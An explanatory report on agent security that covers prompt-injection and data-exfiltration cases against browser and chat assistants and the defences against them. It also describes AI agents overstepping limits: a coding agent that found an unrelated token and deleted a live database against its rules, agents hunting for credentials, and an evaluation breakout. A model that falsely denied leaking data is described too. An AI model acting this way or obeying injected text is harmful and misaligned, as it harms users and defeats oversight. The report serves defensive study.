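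One of these components, the gating function, decides which origins are relevant to the task. In the full design, it keeps two lists for each session, one of origins the agent can read and one of origins where it can also click and type.

If a reporter asks the agent to copy dates from a council's planning website into an online spreadsheet, the council's site belongs on the read-only list and the spreadsheet on the read-write list. A public comment on the council's site might contain an instruction to open Gmail, and the planner might propose doing so. But Gmail is on neither list, and the gating function does not receive the comment as input, so it has no basis for adding Gmail. Chrome also hides from the agent any embedded material, such as advertisements, that comes from an unlisted origin.

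A web address can carry stolen data, as the image address did in EchoLeak. Google's software therefore lets the model write only known, public addresses. This check follows a fixed rule rather than a model's judgement.

Another component, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate Gemini model that compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so an attacker can't send it instructions directly. This also leaves it with less information. It should be good at spotting an action unrelated to the task, such as opening a bank's website while copying planning dates. It would probably be worse at spotting an expected action that contains something wrong, such as a reply to the right person with a paragraph copied from somebody else's email.

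Parker writes that the first version of the design tracked only the list of origins where the agent could act. It therefore limited where the agent could click and type, but did not yet separately limit what the agent could read.

Even the full design can't separate content that shares an origin. All of a reporter's Gmail is on mail.google.com, so an agent that needs Gmail for its task can reach both the hostile tip and the source's messages. Similarly, an agent allowed to write on Google Docs might be able to write into a document the attacker owns, much as EchoLeak sent data out through services Microsoft had approved.

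Chrome's agent also needs the user's confirmation before it visits sites on a fixed list, such as those for banking or medical records, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model cannot access directly. According to Parker, it will also "try to" pause for confirmation before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. Google can guarantee the check on listed sites more easily than the one on consequential actions, because comparing a site with a list is simpler than recognising every such action. Google Cloud describes the critic and the limits on origins as protections for Chrome auto browse, the feature that carries out multi-step tasks.

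### OpenAI's logged-out mode

OpenAI offered a simpler form of separation in Atlas, the browser it launched in October 2025. In logged-out mode, the agent worked without the user's account credentials (Fortune, 2025). An attacker who took control of the agent could still mislead the user or misuse a public form, but could not search the user's mailbox. Atlas also had a "Watch Mode", meant to keep users alert while the agent worked on sensitive sites.

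OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) recommends using logged-out mode when a task doesn't require an account, and otherwise signing in only to the sites the task needs. Most of the post describes a different defence, an automated attacker that OpenAI built to find weaknesses before criminals did.

The attacker was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It proposed an injection and sent it to a simulator, which returned a record of how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's reasoning. The attacker then revised the injection and tried again. OpenAI does not show the agent's reasoning to outsiders, so its attacker had an advantage over real ones. The attacker found injections that led the agent through tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent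 to resist these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

In one demonstration, the automated attacker put a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. Logged-out mode would have prevented this only by blocking access to the mailbox, which the agent needed to write the reply. Like Google's lists of origins, the mode works best for tasks that don't involve private accounts.

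Some attacks work without a login. Fortune reports that one Atlas user built a page with buttons that secretly copied a malicious link to the clipboard when the agent clicked them. Someone using the agent might later paste the link into another program without noticing.

OpenAI retired Atlas in August 2026, so its logged-out mode is no longer available. The closest replacement is an assistant's own browser in which the user hasn't logged in to anything. For example, OpenAI's guide *Codex Chrome extension* recommends the Codex coding agent's built-in browser for public pages and the extension for sites that need the user's login.

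### Anthropic's approval modes and site permissions

Anthropic leaves more of these decisions to the user. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes, two of which appear in Manifold's report under older names. "Manually approve" was called "Ask before acting", and "Skip all approvals" was called "Act without asking". In the intermediate mode, "Automatically approve", software checks each action, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and asks the user when necessary.

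Automatic mode is now the default in the newer version of the side panel, where users talk to Claude next to a web page. This changes the protection that kept Manifold's rating at 7.7, because in July the default required a person to click before Claude read any mail. A check for unsafe actions might not block Claude from reading its user's inbox, because that is an ordinary request.

Users can approve a site once or permanently. Even on permanently approved sites, Claude must ask before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorisation. Administrators of business accounts can also restrict Claude to sites on an allowlist or block it from sites on a blocklist.

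Anthropic also lists actions that Claude may not take in any mode, including making purchases, permanently deleting emails and completing instructions found in emails or web pages. The last rule is a sensible ban on obeying prompt injections, but enforcing it requires recognising the injection, which attackers try to prevent. The rule on purchases is also unclear, because Anthropic's product page, *Claude in Chrome*, describes Claude as asking before it buys anything. Users therefore shouldn't count on an absolute ban.

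### The products in late 2026

OpenAI scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August and moved its browsing functions into ChatGPT and Codex. Atlas no longer receives updates, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. GadgetBond reported in *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) that Claude in Chrome became generally available on all paid plans later that month, though Anthropic's help pages still described the side panel as a beta.

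Anthropic also gave Claude its own browser that month. Claude can't see the tabs, bookmarks or passwords in the user's normal browser, according to Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork*. MacStories' *Anthropic Introduces an In-App Browser for Claude Cowork* describes a similar browser in ChatGPT, which keeps the login process separate from the model's activity and checks login pages for signs of phishing.

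| Product | Logins it can use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome, with auto browse | Those in the user's Chrome | Google's software selects the sites for each task; the user confirms sensitive steps |
| ChatGPT extension for Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome | Chat mode reads tabs; Work mode can also operate them |
| Codex extension for Chrome | Those in the Chrome profile where the user installs it | The user approves each new site by default; allowlist and blocklist |
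| Claude in Chrome | Those in the user's Chrome | Three approval modes; site permissions; administrators' lists |
| ChatGPT's own browser | Those the user enters there | Separate from the user's normal browser |
| Claude's own browser | Those the user enters or imports | Separate from the user's normal browser; site permissions |

The extensions for Codex and Claude have much broader access to Chrome than their settings suggest. According to OpenAI's guide, Chrome may ask the user to let Codex "read and change all your data on all websites". Codex applies its own, narrower limits. If a bug lets someone bypass them, Chrome will not stop the extension from opening another site, because the user has already given it access to all sites.

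### How often attacks succeed

These companies have published few figures that would help a user choose between their assistants. When Anthropic (2025) announced its extension in August 2025, it reported a test with 123 attack cases covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with the safeguards Anthropic had at launch.

That test is more than a year old, and the models and safeguards have changed since. It used a fixed set of cases, not an adaptive attack. It also differed too much from the later tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for a comparison to show whether Claude had become safer in between.

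Neither Parker nor OpenAI's post on Atlas gives an attack success rate. Parker writes that Google measures the rate to see whether each engineering change helps, so it presumably has the figures. Customers would find those figures, published with the test design and the number of attempts allowed, more useful than another description of layered defences.

These rates also wouldn't cover a flaw like Manifold's, because they measure how often hostile content changes what the agent does, and a forged click doesn't require any.

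### What a user can do

When Anthropic announced its extension, Willison (2025) called the company's approach the most open-eyed he had seen, but thought it unreasonable to expect end users to make good decisions about the security risks. His objection applies most strongly to settings that require a decision every few minutes. The options below are in order of strength, and the first two mostly require only one decision.

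**A separate device** gives the strongest protection. If the computer has never held the user's files or logins, an agent that goes wrong on it has little to steal or damage. But signing in to the assistant's account can reconnect the device to the user's other services. According to Anthropic's product page, a user's existing connectors are available in the side panel without any setup in the browser. Someone who has connected Gmail to Claude and then signs in to the same Claude account on a clean laptop may therefore give the assistant access to Gmail on that laptop.

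The connection can also put the user's main computer at risk. In *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026), Weizman reported that a malicious extension could use Claude's Dispatch feature to run code on another computer signed in to the same Claude account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other features let a web page direct an agent on a computer in much the same way. A separate device therefore needs a separate assistant account with no connectors. Even then, the device can't protect anything the user copies onto it, and the provider still receives what the assistant reads.

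**A separate browser profile with no logins** is cheaper than a separate device and nearly as useful for research on public websites. A Chrome profile has its own cookies, history, saved passwords and extensions. If the assistant is the only extension in the profile, no other extension can forge a click there. However, the user's files are on the same computer, and an assistant linked to a desktop program may be able to reach them. The user also has to avoid logging in to an account for one task and leaving it open. As with a separate device, connectors can still give the assistant access to private accounts.

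An assistant's own browser offers similar separation, as long as the user doesn't import logins into it. eWeek's *Anthropic Gives Claude Its Own Browser for Web Tasks* reports that Claude's import screen excludes banking, email and single-sign-on sites by default, but according to an Anthropic support page, every site in the list starts selected, with those sites labelled and listed first. It is safer to check the list before confirming, or to skip the import and log in by hand to the one site needed.

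**A site allowlist** is the next best choice when the agent has to use an account. It would keep an agent that is working on a spreadsheet from opening the user's bank site, even if the user is logged in to both. It doesn't separate private data from hostile content on the same site, and allowed sites can include comments, shared files or messages from strangers. The list also relies on the assistant's software to enforce it. A user who clicks "always allow" at every prompt will gradually build a list that excludes very little.

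**Confirmation of each action** is the weakest of the four, but still worth having. In Manifold's attack, the approval box was the only thing protecting the mailbox from the forged click. But the user has to notice that a request is wrong, and most testers of Anthropic's coding agent let a plainly dangerous one through. A browser task may also require dozens of clicks, most of them harmless, and a request to open Gmail looks the same whether it results from the user's instructions or an attacker's. By the time Claude asks permission to send a message, it may already have read the private mail the message contains.

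## A database deleted in nine seconds: limiting actions and credentials

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. Nobody had attacked the company or planted instructions for the agent. The deletion took nine seconds, the founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which he posted on X the next day.

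The agent had a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes. The volume held the live database, and Railway kept PocketOS's backups on the same volume.

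On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, then stepped in, and that Railway had recovered the data by Sunday, within 30 minutes of Cooper making contact with Crane. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says the data had apparently been fully recovered and that neither Cursor nor Anthropic seemed to have made a statement.

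### What the token allowed

Crane complained that Railway's tokens had no limits by action, environment or resource, so each one was "effectively root", with unrestricted control. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that a token could cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project and even a single environment within it. He adds that outside apps could get more specific permissions through a login screen. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

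A narrower Railway token might not have saved the database, though. The account, workspace and project levels limit where a token works, but Abdelwahab describes no limit on what it can do there. A token for managing the live service's domains has to work on the live service, so it might still have been able to delete the live volume. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. Some companies offer roughly this kind of key. *Custom access and saved presets for API keys* (Allam, 2026) describes keys for the developer service Trigger.dev that can have an expiry date, a list of permitted network addresses and a separate permission level for each of 15 areas.

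Expiry deals with forgotten credentials. If Crane's token had stopped working once he finished with the domains, the agent could not have used it. Old tokens are dangerous even when no agent is involved. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), an intruder took stored customer secrets from up to 1.85% of Railway's workspaces in October 2026. Tokens are also easy to lose track of. Until November, only the person who had created a workspace token on Railway could see or revoke it, but administrators can now do both (Railway, *Changelog #0315*, 2026).

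But nobody had given the agent this token. Even if PocketOS had issued Cursor its own narrow credential, the agent could still have found the broad one. An agent's real scope therefore includes every working credential in the files it can read. People who don't write software have the same problem if they keep passwords in a document on a shared drive, or if a colleague once emailed them the login for the publishing system. An assistant that can search the drive or mailbox can find those passwords, and a browser assistant can use them. Passwords are safer in a password manager that the assistant can't open.

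### Why the written rules did not stop it

Crane says that both Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules told the agent not to take actions like this. When he asked it for an explanation, it produced what he calls a confession, which listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The facts in the text match Crane's account, but the text is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a language model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation based on the record it has, whether or not the explanation is true.

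One of the rules it quoted prohibits destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, unless the user explicitly asks for them. A sensible employee would have understood that the rule applied even more strongly to a database. But deleting a volume isn't a git command, so software enforcing the rule to the letter would have allowed the deletion.

The larger problem is that the rules were text in the model's context, which could influence its output but couldn't block any action. Prompt injection works for the same reason, though here the pressure came from the agent's own task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published the month before, describes a very similar incident inside the company. An agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching settings files for other tokens. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and distinguishes it from honest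 mistakes, such as treating a shared resource as if it existed only for testing. The PocketOS agent seems to have done both.

### Separate systems, delays and backups

PocketOS had separated its test system from its live one, but a single token worked on both. Separation protects a live system only if the agent cannot reach any credential that works on it. In an office, giving the assistant its own folder and account serves the same purpose.

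Railway already had a safeguard that would have made the deletion harmless. When a customer deleted a volume through its website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it. Railway erased the volume at once if a program sent the same request, although an agent is at least as likely as a person to delete the wrong thing. The documentation mentioned the difference in timing, and an employee explained it in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April.

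Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to every deletion, which can cause some confusion. In a later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw that the volumes were still listed, assumed the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. Railway had queued the deletions and emailed a link to cancel them. Being able to undo a mistake is worth some confusion, but somebody has to notice the mistake in time. A delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, when an office may be empty. An agent that tidies the mailbox might also archive the warning email.

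A delay after the event can't help with disclosure, so any delay there has to come before the assistant sends the message.

Backups, the last resort, need to be stored where the agent's credentials don't work. Crane objected that Railway kept its backups on the same volume as the original data, so they would disappear with it. Abdelwahab replied that the deletion had made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. The agent couldn't access those copies, but they were of no use to Crane for two days because he didn't know he could get the data back.

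*Developer's AI agent nukes live code and backups*, a Freedom of the Press Foundation newsletter, advises journalists to give agents extremely limited permissions and to keep important data in more than one form, such as a cloud copy and a local one. It partly blames a decision to give the agent access to the live system. By Crane's account nobody made that decision, which makes the advice about permissions harder to follow than it sounds. An unplugged drive works as a backup, but a folder that syncs between a laptop and the cloud doesn't, because a deletion on one side spreads to the other. Every extra copy of confidential material also needs protecting.

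### Which actions need a person's approval

Many actions don't need approval, and some shouldn't be available to an agent at all. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software then blocks the dangerous ones, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person for approval. A reporter's AI assistant could label messages and save drafts without approval. It would need approval to write to anyone outside a short list, and it could never permanently delete mail or change the account's password.

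Crane wants destructive actions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. His suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving by text message or email. But an agent can also type a name, and an agent connected to the mailbox could read an emailed code. A confirmation on a phone the agent can't access would be better.

This only helps if people read what they are approving. In March, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Attentive users might also approve nearly everything, since most requests are harmless, but the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them before starting work. Although some of those rejections will have been about taste, not safety, they suggest that people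 look harder at occasional questions about the whole task than at frequent questions about single commands.

The Anthropic experiment in which most paid testers let a dangerous command through supports the same conclusion. Testers refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They may have been more careless than usual because they were working in an artificial environment with none of their own data at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to welcome the result, because it was about to make an automated check the default.

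That check missed 17% of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's earlier tests in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is compatible with its experiment if people are asked rarely enough that they pay attention.

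Fewer approval requests won't necessarily be enough, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. Some of the seven were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% of participants let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and 35% let it read private messages.

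Another group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked, they approved 66.8% of the requests that went beyond the task. They saw fewer requests in total than the first group, so fatigue from the number of requests can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps people who had already chosen to be asked felt they had done their checking, but Yan's data don't settle this. The "never" rules, which few people chose, blocked all 31 of the unwanted actions they covered, so it is better to rule out once, in advance, anything an assistant should never do.

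### What the approver must see

Even a careful person can't judge an agent's request if it leaves out important facts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

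*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case. A user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A hostile note from a vendor makes the agent copy the raw invoice data into a report, then ask for permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct, the file name is ordinary, and nothing in the request shows that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

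They asked 80 volunteers to judge such requests, half of them unsafe, with four amounts of information:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
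| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last step only reorganised those facts and may have made no difference to unsafe approvals. The adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 more. Even with the best version, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, nearly all requests are harmless, so reviewers would probably be less alert.

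Hossain and colleagues take the facts on the screen from a log kept by separate software, not from the agent's description of its own work. This matters in cases like PocketOS too, because the agent apparently misunderstood what it was deleting. Seeing the exact command would not have helped Crane much either, because it identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. He needed to read that the command would delete the live database and its backups, and that he could not undo it. Railway was better placed than Cursor to know this, which is a good reason for the service that holds the data to ask for confirmation.

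### Separating the proposal from the approval

Accountants have long required that different people propose and approve a sensitive transaction. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this rule to agents that run commands on a computer. A planner drafts each action. A gate, which is ordinary software with fixed rules, allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person, and treats no reply as a refusal. A separate executor carries out only what the gate has approved, and an auditor reviews the log. The agent can't change the gate, its rules or the log. The executor does much the same job as the monitor in OpenSSH.

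Each approval covers the exact contents of the file that will run and works only once. Jing added both conditions after tests showed that an agent could get around earlier versions, first by swapping in another file after getting a harmless one approved, and later by reusing an old approval.

The test set has 313 cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous commands, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden action, 31 attempts to tamper with approvals, and 32 faults such as a missing rule file. Of the disguised commands that could run, 98.3% succeeded with no protection and 43.6% with a simple gate. The full arrangement reduced this to 30.8%, and adding the operating system's sandbox reduced it to 7.7%. Jing acknowledges that a large part of the protection came from the sandbox.

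In return, the system refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks (11.1%). With so few tasks, the true rate could be from 5% to 22%. The gate refused none of them, and all six refusals happened because the sandbox allowed work in fewer places than the gate did. Matching their limits more closely might let the system complete some of the refused tasks.

The 7.7% is partly a prediction, because Jing used a simulation of the sandbox for the full test. When he ran 66 of the attacks against the real sandbox, five had an effect, nearly the same rate, but none of the five were attacks the simulation had predicted would succeed. One deleted a file on another disk, where the sandbox blocked the agent from writing but not from deleting, and triggered no warning. Agents can also break out of isolation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a supposedly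 isolated evaluation that the research organisation METR later investigated.

Jing also tested whether written instructions alone could prevent dangerous operations. He instructed three models to require explicit approval before anything dangerous, and by his count they permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations. This overstates the failure, because his main figures treat a request for approval as permission, on the assumption that an agent would approve its own request. A model that asked first, as instructed, was therefore counted as failing. His finding about consistency is stronger evidence against relying on instructions. When he gave a model the same case five times, all five answers agreed in only about half to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

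These tests involved one Windows computer, whereas PocketOS's data was on Railway's servers. A gate on Crane's machine would have stopped the deletion only if it had a rule covering requests to Railway. Storing the Railway token with the executor, and keeping it out of every file the agent could read, would have been more reliable. The agent could then have asked the executor to change a domain, but not to delete a volume.

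## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode: closing the exits

An attacker who takes control of an assistant still needs a way to get the data out. OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, to remove as many of those ways as it can by turning off or restricting the features that connect ChatGPT to the web and to other services. The setting doesn't keep hostile text away from the model or stop the model from following it.

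OpenAI made Lockdown Mode available to organisations on the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans on 13 February 2026, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). On 4 June, it began extending the mode to personal accounts, including free ones, and to business accounts that customers set up themselves.

### What the setting turns off

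A help page, OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, lists the limits. The last column below gives the exit that each one closes.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on | How data could otherwise leave |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | In the address of a requested page |
| Images in answers | ChatGPT may not display images or fetch them from the web | In the address of an image |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports | Off | In the many page requests it makes |
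| Agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites | Off | In forms, messages and page requests |
| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Users can't let its code use the network | In requests the code makes |
| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse | In the address of a file |
| Apps, on personal accounts | Live access and changes blocked where they conflict with the mode's protections | In searches, and in anything written to the app |

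Users can still upload files, generate images and share conversations. The mode has no effect on network access in Codex, so it doesn't protect a reporter who opens the same confidential folder there.

In 2025, the security company Radware showed that a hostile email could make ChatGPT's deep research agent collect private information from a connected Gmail account and send it to an attacker's server, according to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026). Lockdown Mode should prevent this kind of attack because it disables that agent.

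OpenAI calls these limits deterministic, meaning that software applies them by a fixed rule whatever the model produces. This gives them an advantage over a model trained to resist attacks, because every attempt to use a disabled feature fails. Repeated attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, were far more likely to succeed than a single one.

### Cached and live browsing

Live browsing can leak private data because the address ChatGPT requests can carry that data to whoever runs the site. EchoLeak exploited the same weakness with an image. In cached browsing, ChatGPT reads a copy of the page that OpenAI stored earlier. OpenAI says no live request leaves its network, so the site's owner learns nothing about what ChatGPT looked up. This is stricter than Chrome's rule, which lets Google's agent write only known, public addresses. Under that rule, the request still reaches the site, and the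 agent's choice of page can reveal a little information.

Stored pages may be out of date or missing. Cached browsing would be fine for background on a property developer, but not for checking whether the council changed its agenda this morning. The stored copies can also contain prompt injections, since OpenAI copies whatever was on the page.

### Choosing apps and single actions

In workspaces that an organisation manages, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app, because some essential work depends on them. Administrators create a role for people who need the mode, then choose which apps those people can use and what they can do in each. They might let reporters search a shared drive, for example, but not create or share files on it. If a reporter also has another role that allows more, the Lockdown Mode limits still apply.

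OpenAI's advice to administrators depends largely on who could see the result of an action. OpenAI recommends against any action in an app the organisation doesn't trust, including reading, because a search sends words to the company that runs the app, and those words can contain private data. It also recommends against writing to a trusted app if an outsider might see the result. For example, if a freelancer can open a spreadsheet, adding a row to it can expose private data to them.

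OpenAI rates three kinds of access as medium risk and none as low risk. The first is writing where only trusted people can see the result. The second is reading from a trusted app, which sends nothing to an attacker but brings private data into the context, where it could leak by another route. The third is searching an index that administrators built in advance, which works much like cached browsing.

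Asking who can see the result is a good test, and it would have revealed the weakness in a rule that lets an assistant write to any service on an approved list. But administrators can apply the test only if they know who can open each folder, channel and document, and the over-sharing that Copilot exposes shows that many don't.

### What an injection can still do

If the reporter turns on Lockdown Mode and uploads the night's twelve tips as a file, the hostile tip still enters the context. It can't make ChatGPT load a live page from the attacker's server, but it could make the summary leave out another tip or describe a well-documented one as a hoax. OpenAI acknowledges that instructions in an uploaded file or a cached page can still make an answer wrong. Closing more exits won't keep the reporter from ignoring an important tip because of a wrong summary. The reporter would have to read the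 tips, or at least check the summary against them.

An attacker might also get data out through the reporter. A manipulated answer could recommend sending a leaked document to a "verification service", and a reporter who trusted the answer might do it. Clicking a link could also send data out. OpenAI doesn't list links among the things Lockdown Mode turns off, although ChatGPT has other protections against data theft through web addresses.

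Memory, which lets ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations, works as usual in Lockdown Mode. Users of personal accounts can turn the mode off for a single chat, perhaps to search the live web. Details from protected chats might then turn up in an unprotected one, so it's safer to turn memory off too.

The mode also doesn't limit what OpenAI itself receives. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI may use the conversations to improve its models.

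### Name lookups from the code sandbox

In 2026 researchers found several exits in ChatGPT that OpenAI had overlooked or not yet closed. These exits are a useful test of Lockdown Mode because its protection depends on OpenAI knowing where the exits are.

ChatGPT can write and run small programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox that OpenAI had said could not make direct requests to the internet. On 30 March 2026, the security company Check Point reported in *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* that data could get out anyway.

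Before a computer can connect to a website, it has to look up the numeric address for the site's name. The lookup can pass through several servers until it reaches one that the name's owner controls. OpenAI had blocked ordinary connections from the sandbox but left lookups working. The names in the lookups could carry private data out, and the replies could bring in an attacker's commands.

The attack started only if the victim pasted a hostile prompt into ChatGPT or used a hostile custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has set up with their own instructions. Pasting a hostile prompt is a plausible mistake because many websites offer prompts that supposedly make ChatGPT more productive. A pasted prompt also appears in the conversation as the user's own message, so a defence that treats only emails and web pages as untrusted would miss it.

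Check Point demonstrated the attack with a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded lab results and described symptoms. ChatGPT gave an ordinary-looking assessment, while the researchers' server received the patient's name and the assessment. When the user asked whether the file had gone anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not. Like Copilot's list of sources in EchoLeak, the model generated this answer, so it was poor evidence of what the software had done.

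ChatGPT normally asks for approval before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service. It didn't ask here because, according to Check Point, the model treated the sandbox as a place data couldn't leave. That mistaken assumption left a way for data to get out and also prevented the warning.

OpenAI had already discovered the underlying problem and finished the fix on 20 February, a week after it launched Lockdown Mode. Check Point's report doesn't mention the mode. Lockdown Mode probably wouldn't have closed this exit during that week, because ChatGPT can still analyse uploaded files in the mode and OpenAI doesn't list running code among the disabled features.

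### A software store that every sandbox could reach

Alexey Bukhteyev of Check Point found another route out of the sandbox and described it in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*. Check Point Research's *AI Research* page dates the report to 8 September 2026.

Code from different ChatGPT accounts runs in different sandboxes, which can't contact each other directly. But programs often need additional software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes fetch it from an internal store. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, a sandbox could attach text to an item in the store, and any other sandbox could read it. OpenAI had blocked direct contact between accounts but overlooked the store they shared.

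An attacker could therefore leave commands in the store from an ordinary ChatGPT account. The victim's ChatGPT would check for them if hostile text had already entered the chat through a pasted prompt, a shared conversation or a custom GPT. In Check Point's demonstration, the victim sent a single ordinary message. ChatGPT answered and also retrieved email from the victim's connected Gmail account, which it passed to the attacker's session through the store.

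This attack exposes a weakness in the idea behind Lockdown Mode. The attacker was another OpenAI customer, so the stolen email could reach them without leaving OpenAI's network. Blocking all requests to outside servers wouldn't have prevented the transfer.

OpenAI has since shut down the store that Check Point used. Neither TechRadar nor eSecurity Planet reports whether the researchers had Lockdown Mode on. On a personal account, the mode should have kept ChatGPT out of Gmail because it blocks live access to outside services, though the conversation itself might still have leaked. In a managed workspace, the result would have depended on whether an administrator had allowed ChatGPT to read Gmail.

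eSecurity Planet also recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app performs an action. Approval might work better here than it usually does. A user who has asked for help with a recipe has good reason to be suspicious if ChatGPT asks to open their mail.

### A preview that could open windows

Check Point's November findings are the clearest test of Lockdown Mode because they show an attack that worked with it on. They concern a feature that displays web pages inside a chat, such as a preview of a page that ChatGPT has coded.

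A page can contain hostile code, so ChatGPT runs the preview in a sandbox. The sandbox keeps the page away from the user's ChatGPT data, and ChatGPT asks for permission before the page contacts another site. ChatGPT also intercepted attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's settings allowed new windows and exempted them from its restrictions. Check Point found a way to open a window that ChatGPT didn't intercept, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). Neither the sandbox nor Lockdown Mode restricted what that window could send.

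OpenAI wrongly assumed that every attempt to open a window would pass through its check. In the ChatGPT Classic desktop app, the attack didn't require a click. Duggan (2026), in *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup*, explains that just talking to a hostile custom GPT could send the user's whole chat history to an attacker. The window could also imitate a ChatGPT update or a login page to install malicious software or steal a password.

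On 18 September OpenAI told Check Point that it had removed the two permissions that let the preview open windows outside the sandbox. This is better than blocking one more kind of attempt, because OpenAI no longer has to anticipate every way a page might try to open a window. Check Point retested the attack, and it no longer worked. Duggan knows of no real attack that used the flaw. ChatGPT has had page previews since February, so the flaw may have existed for up to seven months, but Check Point doesn't say when it first appeared.

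In October, another company, Parameter, found a separate flaw involving the same previews. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) reports that opening a shared ChatGPT conversation could run an attacker's code in the victim's signed-in session. The code could then read private conversations and send them elsewhere. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 26 October. There is little reason to expect that Lockdown Mode would have stopped the attack, because the mode restricts what ChatGPT can connect to, while this code ran in the user's browser with the user's login.

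### Why exits are hard to count

The three exits Check Point found existed for ordinary reasons, since programs look up names and install software, and web pages open windows. People listing ways to send data out of ChatGPT will think of web requests and emails long before a software store. None of the three exits is on OpenAI's list of features that Lockdown Mode limits.

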